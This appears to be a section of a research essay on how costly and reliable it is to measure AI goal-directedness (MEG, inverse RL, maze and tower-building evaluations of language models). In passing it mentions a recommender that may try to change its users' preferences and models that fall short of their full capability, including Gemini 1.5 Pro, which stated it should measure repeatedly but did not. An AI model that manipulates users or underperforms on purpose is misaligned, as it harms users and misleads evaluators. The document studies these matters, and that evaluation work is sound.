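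The gradient doesn't find the best yes-or-no goal, however, so a researcher who wants one still has to search a list. The list is short if few squares are wanted and the grid is small. On 40 squares there are 10,700 goals with one, two or three wanted squares, and scoring them all with ten passes each takes about a second. But on a 100 × 100 grid there are 50 million goals with exactly two wanted squares, and scoring those takes about three months. The agent–device comparison took so little computation because its list contained only four balloons.

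### Planning in the worst case

The operation count shows that soft value iteration takes polynomial time when the horizon is fixed and the transitions are known. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that ordinary planning in finite Markov decision processes is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. A very fast parallel algorithm for it would give one for every other problem solvable in polynomial time, which most researchers consider unlikely.

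A cluster can still help, because it can update all the states at the same time. It can't reduce the number of rounds much, since each round needs the values from the one before. Deterministic worlds are an exception. If we know the best total utility for getting from each state to each other state in n moves, we can find the same for 2n moves by trying every state as the midpoint. Eleven doublings then cover 1,998 decisions. The same method works for soft planning, with sums of exponentials in place of the maximum. But each doubling takes about S³ operations and the table has S² entries, so the method is worthwhile only with a very large number of processors.

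When an episode has no fixed end and a discount factor γ shrinks later utility, the number of rounds depends on γ. Value iteration needs 688 rounds to shrink its error by a factor of 1,000 at γ = 0.99, and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999. Policy iteration, the usual alternative, computes the exact value of the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Littman and colleagues explain that one round takes on the order of S³ + A·S² operations if the program solves the equations directly. For a million states that is at least 10¹⁸ operations, or about 32 years at a billion per second, so large problems need iterative methods that exploit sparsity.

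There are Aˢ deterministic policies, and each round of policy iteration finds a better one, so the method must stop eventually. But *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs deterministic worlds, with at most two actions per state, where the number of rounds grows exponentially with S. In these worlds, successive policies correspond to successive binary numbers. A variant called Dantzig's rule changes only the action with the largest predicted improvement, then recomputes the values. It always finishes in polynomial time in deterministic worlds.

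This result matters for theory but should not worry anyone who scores gridworlds. In Zhong and Ye's exponential construction, a counter with d binary digits takes 118d + 9 states, so even their smallest case, with three digits, needs 363. The discount factor γ must also be so close to 1 that it rounds to 1 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) restates the known result that policy iteration takes polynomial time whenever γ is fixed, and even when γ approaches 1 at a polynomial rate as the problem grows.

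### When the system can't see the whole state

All of this assumes that the system sees which state it is in. MacDermott and colleagues also define MEG for systems that don't, but they give algorithms only for MDPs. In their example, a mouse in a corridor doesn't know its own position or that of the cheese, but at each of two decisions it can smell which way the cheese lies. With two possible smells at each decision, there are at most four sequences, and a computer can plan for each. With 28 decisions there could be 2²⁸ sequences, or about 268 million, and the best move may depend on the whole sequence.

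Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partial observation is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. If the system observes nothing and has to commit to a plan in advance, the problem is NP-complete. They also showed that even after unlimited advance computation, a system with polynomial time and memory for each decision most likely couldn't act optimally.

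Soft planning is no easier, because a program that could quickly compute soft values at every β could also quickly find the optimal expected utility. At a given β, the soft value of the starting state exceeds this utility by at most H · ln A / β. With 28 decisions and four actions, the difference is below 0.01 once β reaches 3,900.

Limiting the system to policies with a short description helps somewhat. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy for a fixed number of steps is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE. For processes with no fixed end, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a sufficiently good policy exists. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out solving a small problem, such as a mouse with two smells and a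 short corridor. But a method that handles a million visible states may not handle a few dozen hidden ones.

### When someone has to learn the transitions

If researchers don't know the transition probabilities, they must estimate them from experience, and the number of samples can matter more than computing time. Theoretical work on IRL gives the closest available results. It usually aims to recover *every* utility function that makes the observed policy optimal. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) points out that recovering just one is trivial, because a utility function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

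Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound for this task. Their algorithm may pick any state and action at any point in the episode and observe where the action leads. To recover the whole set of utility functions with no utility off by more than ε (here a tolerance, not an error rate), it needs on the order of

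H³S²A / ε² samples

if the transition probabilities can change during the episode, and H²S²A / ε² if they can't. The bounds hold even if the algorithm already knows the observed policy. All these samples therefore go into learning the environment. One factor of S comes from the number of states whose actions the algorithm must try, and the other from the number of places each action might lead.

Metelli and colleagues also give the constants. For a world with CliffWorld's dimensions and fixed transition probabilities, utilities between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1/32, an algorithm needs at least 238,000 samples in the worst case. If the probabilities can change, it needs at least 3.3 million. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves the same growth rate up to logarithmic factors, but its guarantee for the fixed case requires about 55 billion samples.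 The bounds are therefore more useful for estimating how the required number of samples grows than for predicting how many a particular experiment needs.

They also assume that the researcher knows nothing about the environment. In the hardest cases, an action can lead to a large share of all the states with nearly equal probability. In CliffWorld, someone who understands the layout needs to estimate only how often the wind blows, and about 2,100 moves are enough to do so with a standard error of 0.01.

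Finding a single non-trivial utility function should take fewer samples. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives an upper bound of order S² log(SA) if some utility function makes the observed policy better than every alternative by a clear margin. The bound is also divided by the smallest probability of reaching any state in one step from the start. With S states, this probability is at most 1/S, so the bound grows at least as fast as S³ log(SA). *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gives a lower bound of order S log S, which leaves a wide gap between the two bounds.

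Zhao and colleagues show that IRL can also work from existing recordings, using a number of episodes and a running time polynomial in the size of the MDP. They conclude that IRL is, in a certain sense, not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the number of episodes depends on how well the recordings cover the situations that matter, so the polynomial bound is of little use if the recorded system never came close to those situations.

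### What linear structure buys

The number of samples needn't grow with S if states resemble each other in a known way. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has d known features, and the transition probabilities and utilities are linear in them, so what the algorithm learns in one state applies to others.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) found in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that this structure isn't enough to recover all compatible utility functions. The algorithm still has to observe the system's choices on the order of S times, because the policy may follow no pattern across states. If the policy is known, about H⁵d² / ε² episodes suffice, regardless of the number of states.

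CATY-IRL checks a given candidate utility function instead of recovering the whole set of compatible ones. It estimates how far the observed policy falls short of the best attainable utility, and classifies the candidate as compatible if the shortfall is small. In a linear MDP, the number of samples this takes doesn't depend on S, even if the policy is unknown. Without linear structure, it takes on the order of H³S²A / ε² episodes.

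The reduction depends on having few features. If we ignore constants, H⁵d² is smaller than H³S²A only above about 140 states when there are ten features, four actions and a horizon of 28. An ordinary gridworld also counts as a linear MDP if every state-action pair gets its own feature, but then d equals S × A and there is no reduction.

### Why a score may need fewer samples

Computing a goal-directedness score doesn't require finding the whole set of compatible utility functions, because the score is a single number. For the mouse that always heads for the cheese, an IRL algorithm that must recover the whole set has to find every utility that could be assigned to missing the cheese, but all of them give the same score of 0.69 nats. The zero function isn't a problem either, because it scores 0.

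Rare states also affect the score less. Lazzati and Metelli bound the number of episodes needed to see every state the system ever visits. If there are 40 such states and the rarest appears in one episode in a thousand, it takes about 6,700 episodes to see them all with 95% probability. But if the system makes only one decision in the rarest state during an episode that reaches it, that state can add at most ln 4 / 1,000 nats, or 0.0014, to the score. A researcher who wants the score to within 0.1 can therefore ignore that state.

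If the goal and the transitions are known, researchers need recordings only to estimate the system's expected utility, and the precision of that estimate doesn't depend directly on S. In the three-cell corridor, the log-probability of an episode under the fitted policy has a standard deviation of about 1 nat, so a hundred episodes give a standard error of about 0.1 nats. A hundred episodes would give the same standard error in a far larger world with the same standard deviation.

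When the goal is unknown, the number of recordings needed grows with S, because a larger table of utilities overfits more. On a grid with 40 squares, 100 recordings keep the excess from overfitting to about 0.2 nats. The growth is linear, so a grid with 10,000 squares needs about 25,000 recordings.

If the transitions are unknown, researchers must also estimate the soft value of the starting state, which depends on what other policies could achieve. Suppose a mouse never enters the second room of a house. If that room contains cheese and the door is open, staying out is evidence that the mouse doesn't want cheese, but not if the door is locked. Recordings of the mouse would look the same in both cases, so someone has to try the door.

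None of this proves that scores need fewer samples in general. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantees relate to those for a single utility function chosen by a criterion such as maximum entropy, which is close to what MEG requires. The lower bounds for IRL do not settle the question because they apply to algorithms that must output much more than a score.

### Costs by method

The table assumes that the transitions are known and the system sees its state. In every row that includes planning, the planning computation grows at least linearly with the number of states, so the last column gives the fastest-growing term beyond that.

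| Method | Problem to solve | How many times | What grows fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, known goal | Soft planning for one β | 10 to 20 with bisection | The horizon, in larger worlds |
| MEG, unknown goal | Soft planning and a gradient | About 1,000 per random start, for each system | Gradient steps and restarts |
| Agent–device posterior | Ordinary planning for one goal | Once per goal in each environment | The list of goals, up to 2ˢ for yes-or-no goals |
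| Sampling ratio, by classifier | Ordinary planning for one random utility function | Thousands per environment | The number of training policies |
| Sampling ratio, by counting | Ordinary planning for one random utility function | About 100 × Aˢ for a typical policy | The number of policies, Aˢ |
| Description-length gap | Search for the shortest programs | No finite number is enough in general | The number of programs, which doubles with each bit of length |

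## How far can these methods reach beyond gridworlds?

A robot arm or a language model has far too many states to list, so each exact step of the calculation needs a substitute. Sampled trajectories can replace exact expectations, trained neural networks can replace soft value iteration, and adversarial training can replace the exact search over utility functions. Sampling makes the score only slightly less accurate, but poor planning does much more damage, because a system that has a goal can seem to have none when the planner fails to find a good way to pursue it.

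### Sampling and training instead of planning

The exact algorithm for MEG computes the soft-optimal policy's expected utility. In a large world, a program can estimate this value by running the policy many times in a simulator and averaging the results. In the three-cell corridor, where the agent moves right with probability 0.9, a hundred runs estimate the soft-optimal policy's success rate with a standard error of 0.04. An error of that size shifts the fitted β by about 0.25 but lowers the score by only 0.005 nats.

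The backward pass is harder to replace. Soft Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the soft value of each action. After every sampled move, it shifts the estimate towards the utility just received plus the soft value of the next state. If actions are continuous, like the thrust of a rotor, the log-sum-exp covers infinitely many actions, so actor–critic methods train a second network to choose among them. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the best-known method of this kind. Each new β requires another training run, unless the networks take β as an input.

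Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that SAC learned to steer a simulated quadrotor along a path under simplified physics but always failed under more realistic physics. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which in their comparison maximizes utility alone, succeeded under the same realistic physics. But PPO can't directly replace SAC when computing a score, because it searches for the best policy rather than the soft-optimal policy at a given β.

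In their toy example of what can go wrong, an action is any number from −1 to 1. At the first decision, negative numbers lead to a good state and positive ones to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. At β = 1, even the exact soft-optimal policy chooses the bad state with probability 0.58, because acting randomly there does not reduce its reward. SAC represented the policy as a bell curve, which has only one peak, and the peak settled in the half that leads to the bad state.

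Fitting β solves part of this problem. Above β = 1.15 the soft-optimal policy favors the good state, and an agent that always earns the 1 is best fitted by an infinite β and scores ln 2 + ln 10, or 3.0 nats. But if the trained planner gives the correct half only a 5% chance, the agent's first choice is ten times less likely under the planner than under random choice. Even if the planner predicts the second choice perfectly, which is ten times better than chance, the two factors cancel and the agent scores 0 despite always earning the 1.

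### What a weak planner does to the score

Any candidate goal gives a lower bound on MEG if the planning is exact. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the bound is only approximate if the values are estimates from sampling or variational methods. The estimated bound can then be too high or too low, depending partly on how the program computes the score.

A program can average the log-probabilities that the trained policy assigns to the system's actions. Alternatively, it can use the identity behind the known-utility score, which subtracts the starting state's soft value from the system's expected utility (both multiplied by β), and estimate the soft value from the trained policy's own utility and entropy. The two methods give the same number with exact planning but not with weaker planners, as in the corridor when β stays at 2.55.

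| Planner | Score from log-probabilities | Score from the soft value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half-trained, acting as if β were 1 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Untrained, moving at random | 0 | 1.43 |

The values in the last column rise because a weak planner underestimates what an agent pursuing the goal could achieve, which makes the system look exceptional. The value 1.43 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1.39.

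Scores computed from log-probabilities are usually too low, but not always. Suppose a network too small to tell the three cells apart trains on the same goal at the same β. It learns to move right with probability 0.91 in every cell, and the score comes out at about 0.73 instead of 0.69. The network predicts the agent better than the true soft-optimal policy does, because the network and the agent both keep moving right even when they can no longer succeed. This network scores about 0.73 by both routes, so although a wide gap between the routes reveals a bad planner, a narrow one proves little.

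A program can compute a valid lower bound on goal-directedness without planning. A network assigns each state a number for each count of decisions left, and the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the average number assigned to the next state. Any such policy is exactly soft-optimal for some utility function over states and time, which we can recover by subtracting each state's soft value from its number. The program can therefore fit the network directly to the recorded actions, provided it knows where the other available actions would have led. But this family of utility functions is so large that, in a world where states rarely recur, it can fit almost any behaviour, and a high lower bound is then weak evidence of goals.

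### Fitting utilities by adversarial training

The exact search for a utility function compares how often the system and the model visit each state. When there are too many states to count visits, adversarial methods train a classifier to tell the system's trajectories from the model's. They alternate this with training the model's policy to produce trajectories that the classifier labels as the system's. According to Ecosyste.ms' *imitation*, a catalogue page for the Python library that MacDermott and colleagues adapted, the library's maximum causal entropy method handles only discrete states and actions. Its two adversarial methods, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), also handle continuous ones.

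GAIL is a poor basis for a goal-directedness score. Its classifier normally takes both states and actions as input, so the policy learns to copy the system, and the policy's log-probabilities then measure how predictable the system is. GAIL also doesn't produce a utility function that another planner could use. AIRL's classifier contains a utility function, which a researcher can restrict to depend only on states.

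Even then, the policy and the utility function change together during training, so the final policy may include behavior that the final utility function doesn't reward. One safeguard is to freeze the utility function, train a new policy on it from scratch, and compute the score with that policy. If the score drops sharply, either the old policy had learned to imitate the system or the new one has failed to learn the task. Several training runs would help distinguish these explanations.

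### Planning for many goals at once

Training a new policy for every candidate goal takes a lot of compute. A goal-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the goal as an input, so one network covers many goals.

In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) trained such a network without demonstrations or rewards. The agent proposes its own goals, practises reaching them, and learns soft values and a policy for each. Another network learns to infer the goal from a trajectory, using practice runs whose goals are known. Given a single demonstration of a new task, the system infers a goal and pursues it without further training. It outperformed earlier methods of this kind on a standard benchmark.

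To compute a goal-directedness score, a researcher could infer the goal from a recording and then look up the probabilities that the goal-conditioned policy assigns to the recorded actions. After training, this takes only one pass through the networks per step. Like Xu and Rivera's classifier, this method needs little computation, but it also returns a goal that the researcher can inspect.

Inferring a system's goal isn't enough to measure its goal-directedness, since some goal will rank highest even if the system moves at random. Wantlin and colleagues explain that the likelihood of a trajectory depends on a normalising constant, which reflects how much reward other trajectories could have collected and so corrects for some goals being easier to reach than others. They find this constant hard to estimate, so they train their goal-guessing network to avoid estimating it. MEG needs either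 essentially the same quantity, in the form of the soft value of the starting state, or reliable action probabilities from the policy.

The method also narrows the utility family to goals of reaching a state. Wantlin and colleagues point out that people who take a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding don't like flights twice as much as weddings, and a goal of reaching the wedding captures this well. But the goal that best explained the agent in the corridor, "stay away from cell 1", has no single destination. The policy also has only one level of randomness per goal, so fitting β would require giving the policy another input.

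Some goal-conditioned policies are trained by imitation rather than for soft optimality. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) train a policy to imitate recorded actions, given a later state from the same recording as its goal. Such a policy often fails on goals that require combining parts of several recordings, so they also train a generative model to generate states that such combinations could reach, and use these as extra goals. Average success rose from 31% to 79% on navigation tasks, from 29% to 56% on tasks with images as input, and from 13% to 52% on manipulation tasks.

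These are large gains for a robot policy, but a score needs a planner that seldom fails. On the manipulation tasks, the policy still fails about half the time, so it may give a low probability to the actions of a system that succeeds. Conversely, if the demonstrators always turned left before picking up an object, the policy learns that habit for every goal, and a system with the same habit will seem more goal-directed than it is. The policy of Lawson and colleagues generates each action by gradually transforming random noise, so finding the probability of a recorded action takes an extra calculation.

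### Running policies that nobody has run

Even with a good planner, computing MEG requires knowing what other policies would achieve, so someone has to run those policies in the environment. This is easy in a video game. For the content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences, it would mean showing people material chosen by policies that deliberately try to change those preferences. Simulated users avoid this ethical problem, but any mistake about how real users would react carries over into the score.

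Training on recordings, as Lawson and colleagues do, avoids new experiments but covers only behaviour that can be pieced together from the recordings.

The situations a system gets into also affect its score. Imagine two mice that behave identically everywhere except at one fork. The first turns left into a room with cheese and spends the next 20 decisions heading for it. The second turns right into a room without cheese and wanders at random. If each move towards the cheese is the only best move, the first mouse scores more than 27 nats for those 20 decisions. The second scores close to 0, although it would also have headed for the cheese if it had been in the first room. MacDermott and colleagues note that the scores of two almost identical policies can therefore differ by an arbitrary amount.

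One remedy for the mice is to test each mouse starting from each room. More generally, a researcher can change the environment and check whether the same utility function still predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues leave this extension of MEG to future work.

### When the states are text

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token counts as an action, the state is all the text so far, which includes every earlier action. Even a utility function restricted to states can therefore reward exactly the text the model generated, and any deterministic model gets the maximum score.

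The random baseline is equally unhelpful for language models, because most of the score would reflect the model's ability to write sensible text, which random tokens almost never form. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token reply can score up to 115 nats. If the reply only selects one of four moves in a maze, the choice of move contributes at most 1.39 nats.

It makes more sense to treat the chosen move as the action and to define utility over something outside the text, such as the model's position in a maze or whether its program passes a test. The researcher then has to guess which outcomes matter. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score may also depend on whether a variable has two possible values or many. For a coding task, "all tests pass" and "the number of tests passed" could give different scores for the same behaviour.

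Their own experiments stop at CliffWorld, and the language-model studies below measure simpler things than MEG.

### Llama 2 with sparse and dense losses

Xu and Rivera extended their comparison of sparse and dense goals from small MDPs and the Taxi game to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of it on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The dense version learned from every token, while the sparse versions learned from only one or ten. Xu and Rivera describe these tokens as randomly chosen, but their selection function takes the last ones.

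They then trained a classifier to tell sparse from dense versions using their internal activations, and tested it on models fine-tuned on another set of mathematics problems, Orca Math. It ranked the one-token models as the sparsest, then the ten-token models, then the dense ones. The order held even when the classifier had seen only ten-token and dense models in training. They report accuracy above 70% for the dense loss.

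So the classifier picked up something that carries over between datasets, but it probably has little to do with goals. In the MDP version, a sparse utility function rewards a few states, and the agent has to plan ahead to reach them. In the language-model version, both losses train the model to predict the next token of a given text, and the sparse loss skips most tokens. None of the models has to plan for a distant reward. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the losses are analogies that don't strictly follow the structure of an MDP.

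A simpler explanation is that the classifier detects how much training signal the weights received, since a dense version learns from far more tokens per problem. The classifier's accuracy also improved as fine-tuning went on, which fits this explanation, but a growing difference in goals would have the same effect. Training a dense version on fewer problems, so that both versions learn from the same number of tokens, would be a good control.

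### GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. Obstacle density ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, they made 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and chose one move at a time. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. A run failed if the model had not reached the goal after one and a half times the number of moves in the shortest path.

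They compared its moves with an optimal policy from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. Their main metric was the share of moves that were optimal. They also measured the entropy of the model's choices and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the optimal policy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

The last two metrics require the probability of each move. The model's own token probabilities are useless for this, because once the model has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. Arghal and colleagues instead counted how often the model made each move in each square over its ten runs on a grid, which gives only rough estimates. If the model visited a square only once, the estimated entropy there is zero, so the true entropy is probably higher than the estimate, especially on large grids where the runs spread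 out. MEG wouldn't need these estimates, because it averages the planner's log-probabilities over the moves that the system made.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% on the most maze-like ones. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. The drop is therefore due to difficulty, not to particular layouts.

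A score like MEG may not fall when accuracy does. Suppose every square has one optimal move and mistakes are spread evenly over the other three. A predictor given the goal and the error rate then gains 1.23 nats per move over random choice on the smallest grids and 0.63 on the largest. But routes on the largest grids are about twice as long, so the total gain per run would be about the same. Exact planning is trivial on grids of at most 225 squares, so anyone with the recordings could compute MEG for the goal square without these assumptions.

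Their experiments with keys are more interesting for a score that searches over goals. Besides the useless key that sometimes drew the model off its path, they tried a key that was needed to open a door, and the model always fetched it and reached the goal. In another test, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

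Comparison with the shortest path can't detect a preference between two equally short paths. MEG can, if its utility family includes keys. If we treat the pick-up as a single choice with even odds, a preference for keys gains 0.06 nats per run. That is weak evidence, but over a hundred runs it adds up to about 6 nats, which is strong evidence. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from its training data, for example from texts about games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included a long explanation of how keys work and emphasized that the model must pick one up before opening a door.

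### Mistakes about the world

A model that pursues its goal well may still choose a bad move because it has misread the grid. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that such errors in an agent's picture of the world strictly limit what its behaviour can reveal about its goals. To look for these errors, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. It classified around 70% of the squares correctly. They then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded grid.

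| Side of grid | Optimal on the real grid | Optimal on the decoded grid | Real mistakes that are optimal on the decoded grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistakes were optimal moves on the decoded grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of failures come from an imprecise picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but by chance, many mistakes would be optimal even on an unrelated grid, since two of the four moves are optimal on an open grid when the goal is diagonally ahead. The real grid also explains the model's moves at least as well as the decoded one at every size. When the researchers replaced a component of the model's activations at a single layer with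 one from a different grid, the move never changed in 456 attempts, so it isn't clear that the model acts on the decoded information. Replacing the activations at all layers together did change the move.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to let MEG's utility function depend on a network's hidden states. That could help with choosing variables, but a utility function over thousands of hidden-state values would also be far easier to overfit.

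### Goal-directedness relative to capability

A low MEG can mean that a system lacks the ability and not the goal. The capability-based measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by researchers from Google DeepMind, the University of Chicago and SaferAI, corrects for this:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

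In one of their tasks, a model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. To measure the model's capability, they ask it to estimate the height of a single block in a separate task, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Two random blocks have an average total height of 15 cm. If the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

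The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do all this without knowing the heights in advance. The tests covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

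The goal-directedness score differed from plain performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower. The models ranked similarly across tasks, and the ranking largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to reach its full capability.

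If a strong and a weak model build equally tall towers, they get the same known-utility MEG, but the weak one scores higher on a measure that accounts for capability. The capability-based measure is therefore better for finding a model that isn't using its full capability, while MEG is better for showing how much of a model's behavior a goal explains.

The method assumes that models do their best in the short tasks. If a model is just as careless when it measures a single block, the method underestimates its capability and gives it too high a score. The researchers also left out runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. If the model had given up or got stuck in some of those runs, the weaker models' scores may be too high.

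The measure also scores models only on the goal in the prompt. The researchers note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring every block ten times. A model that stops after one measurement could be pursuing that other goal very competently. To test this with unknown-utility MEG, the utility family would have to include both the number of steps and the tower's height, and the planner would need a model of how much each extra measurement improves the tower.
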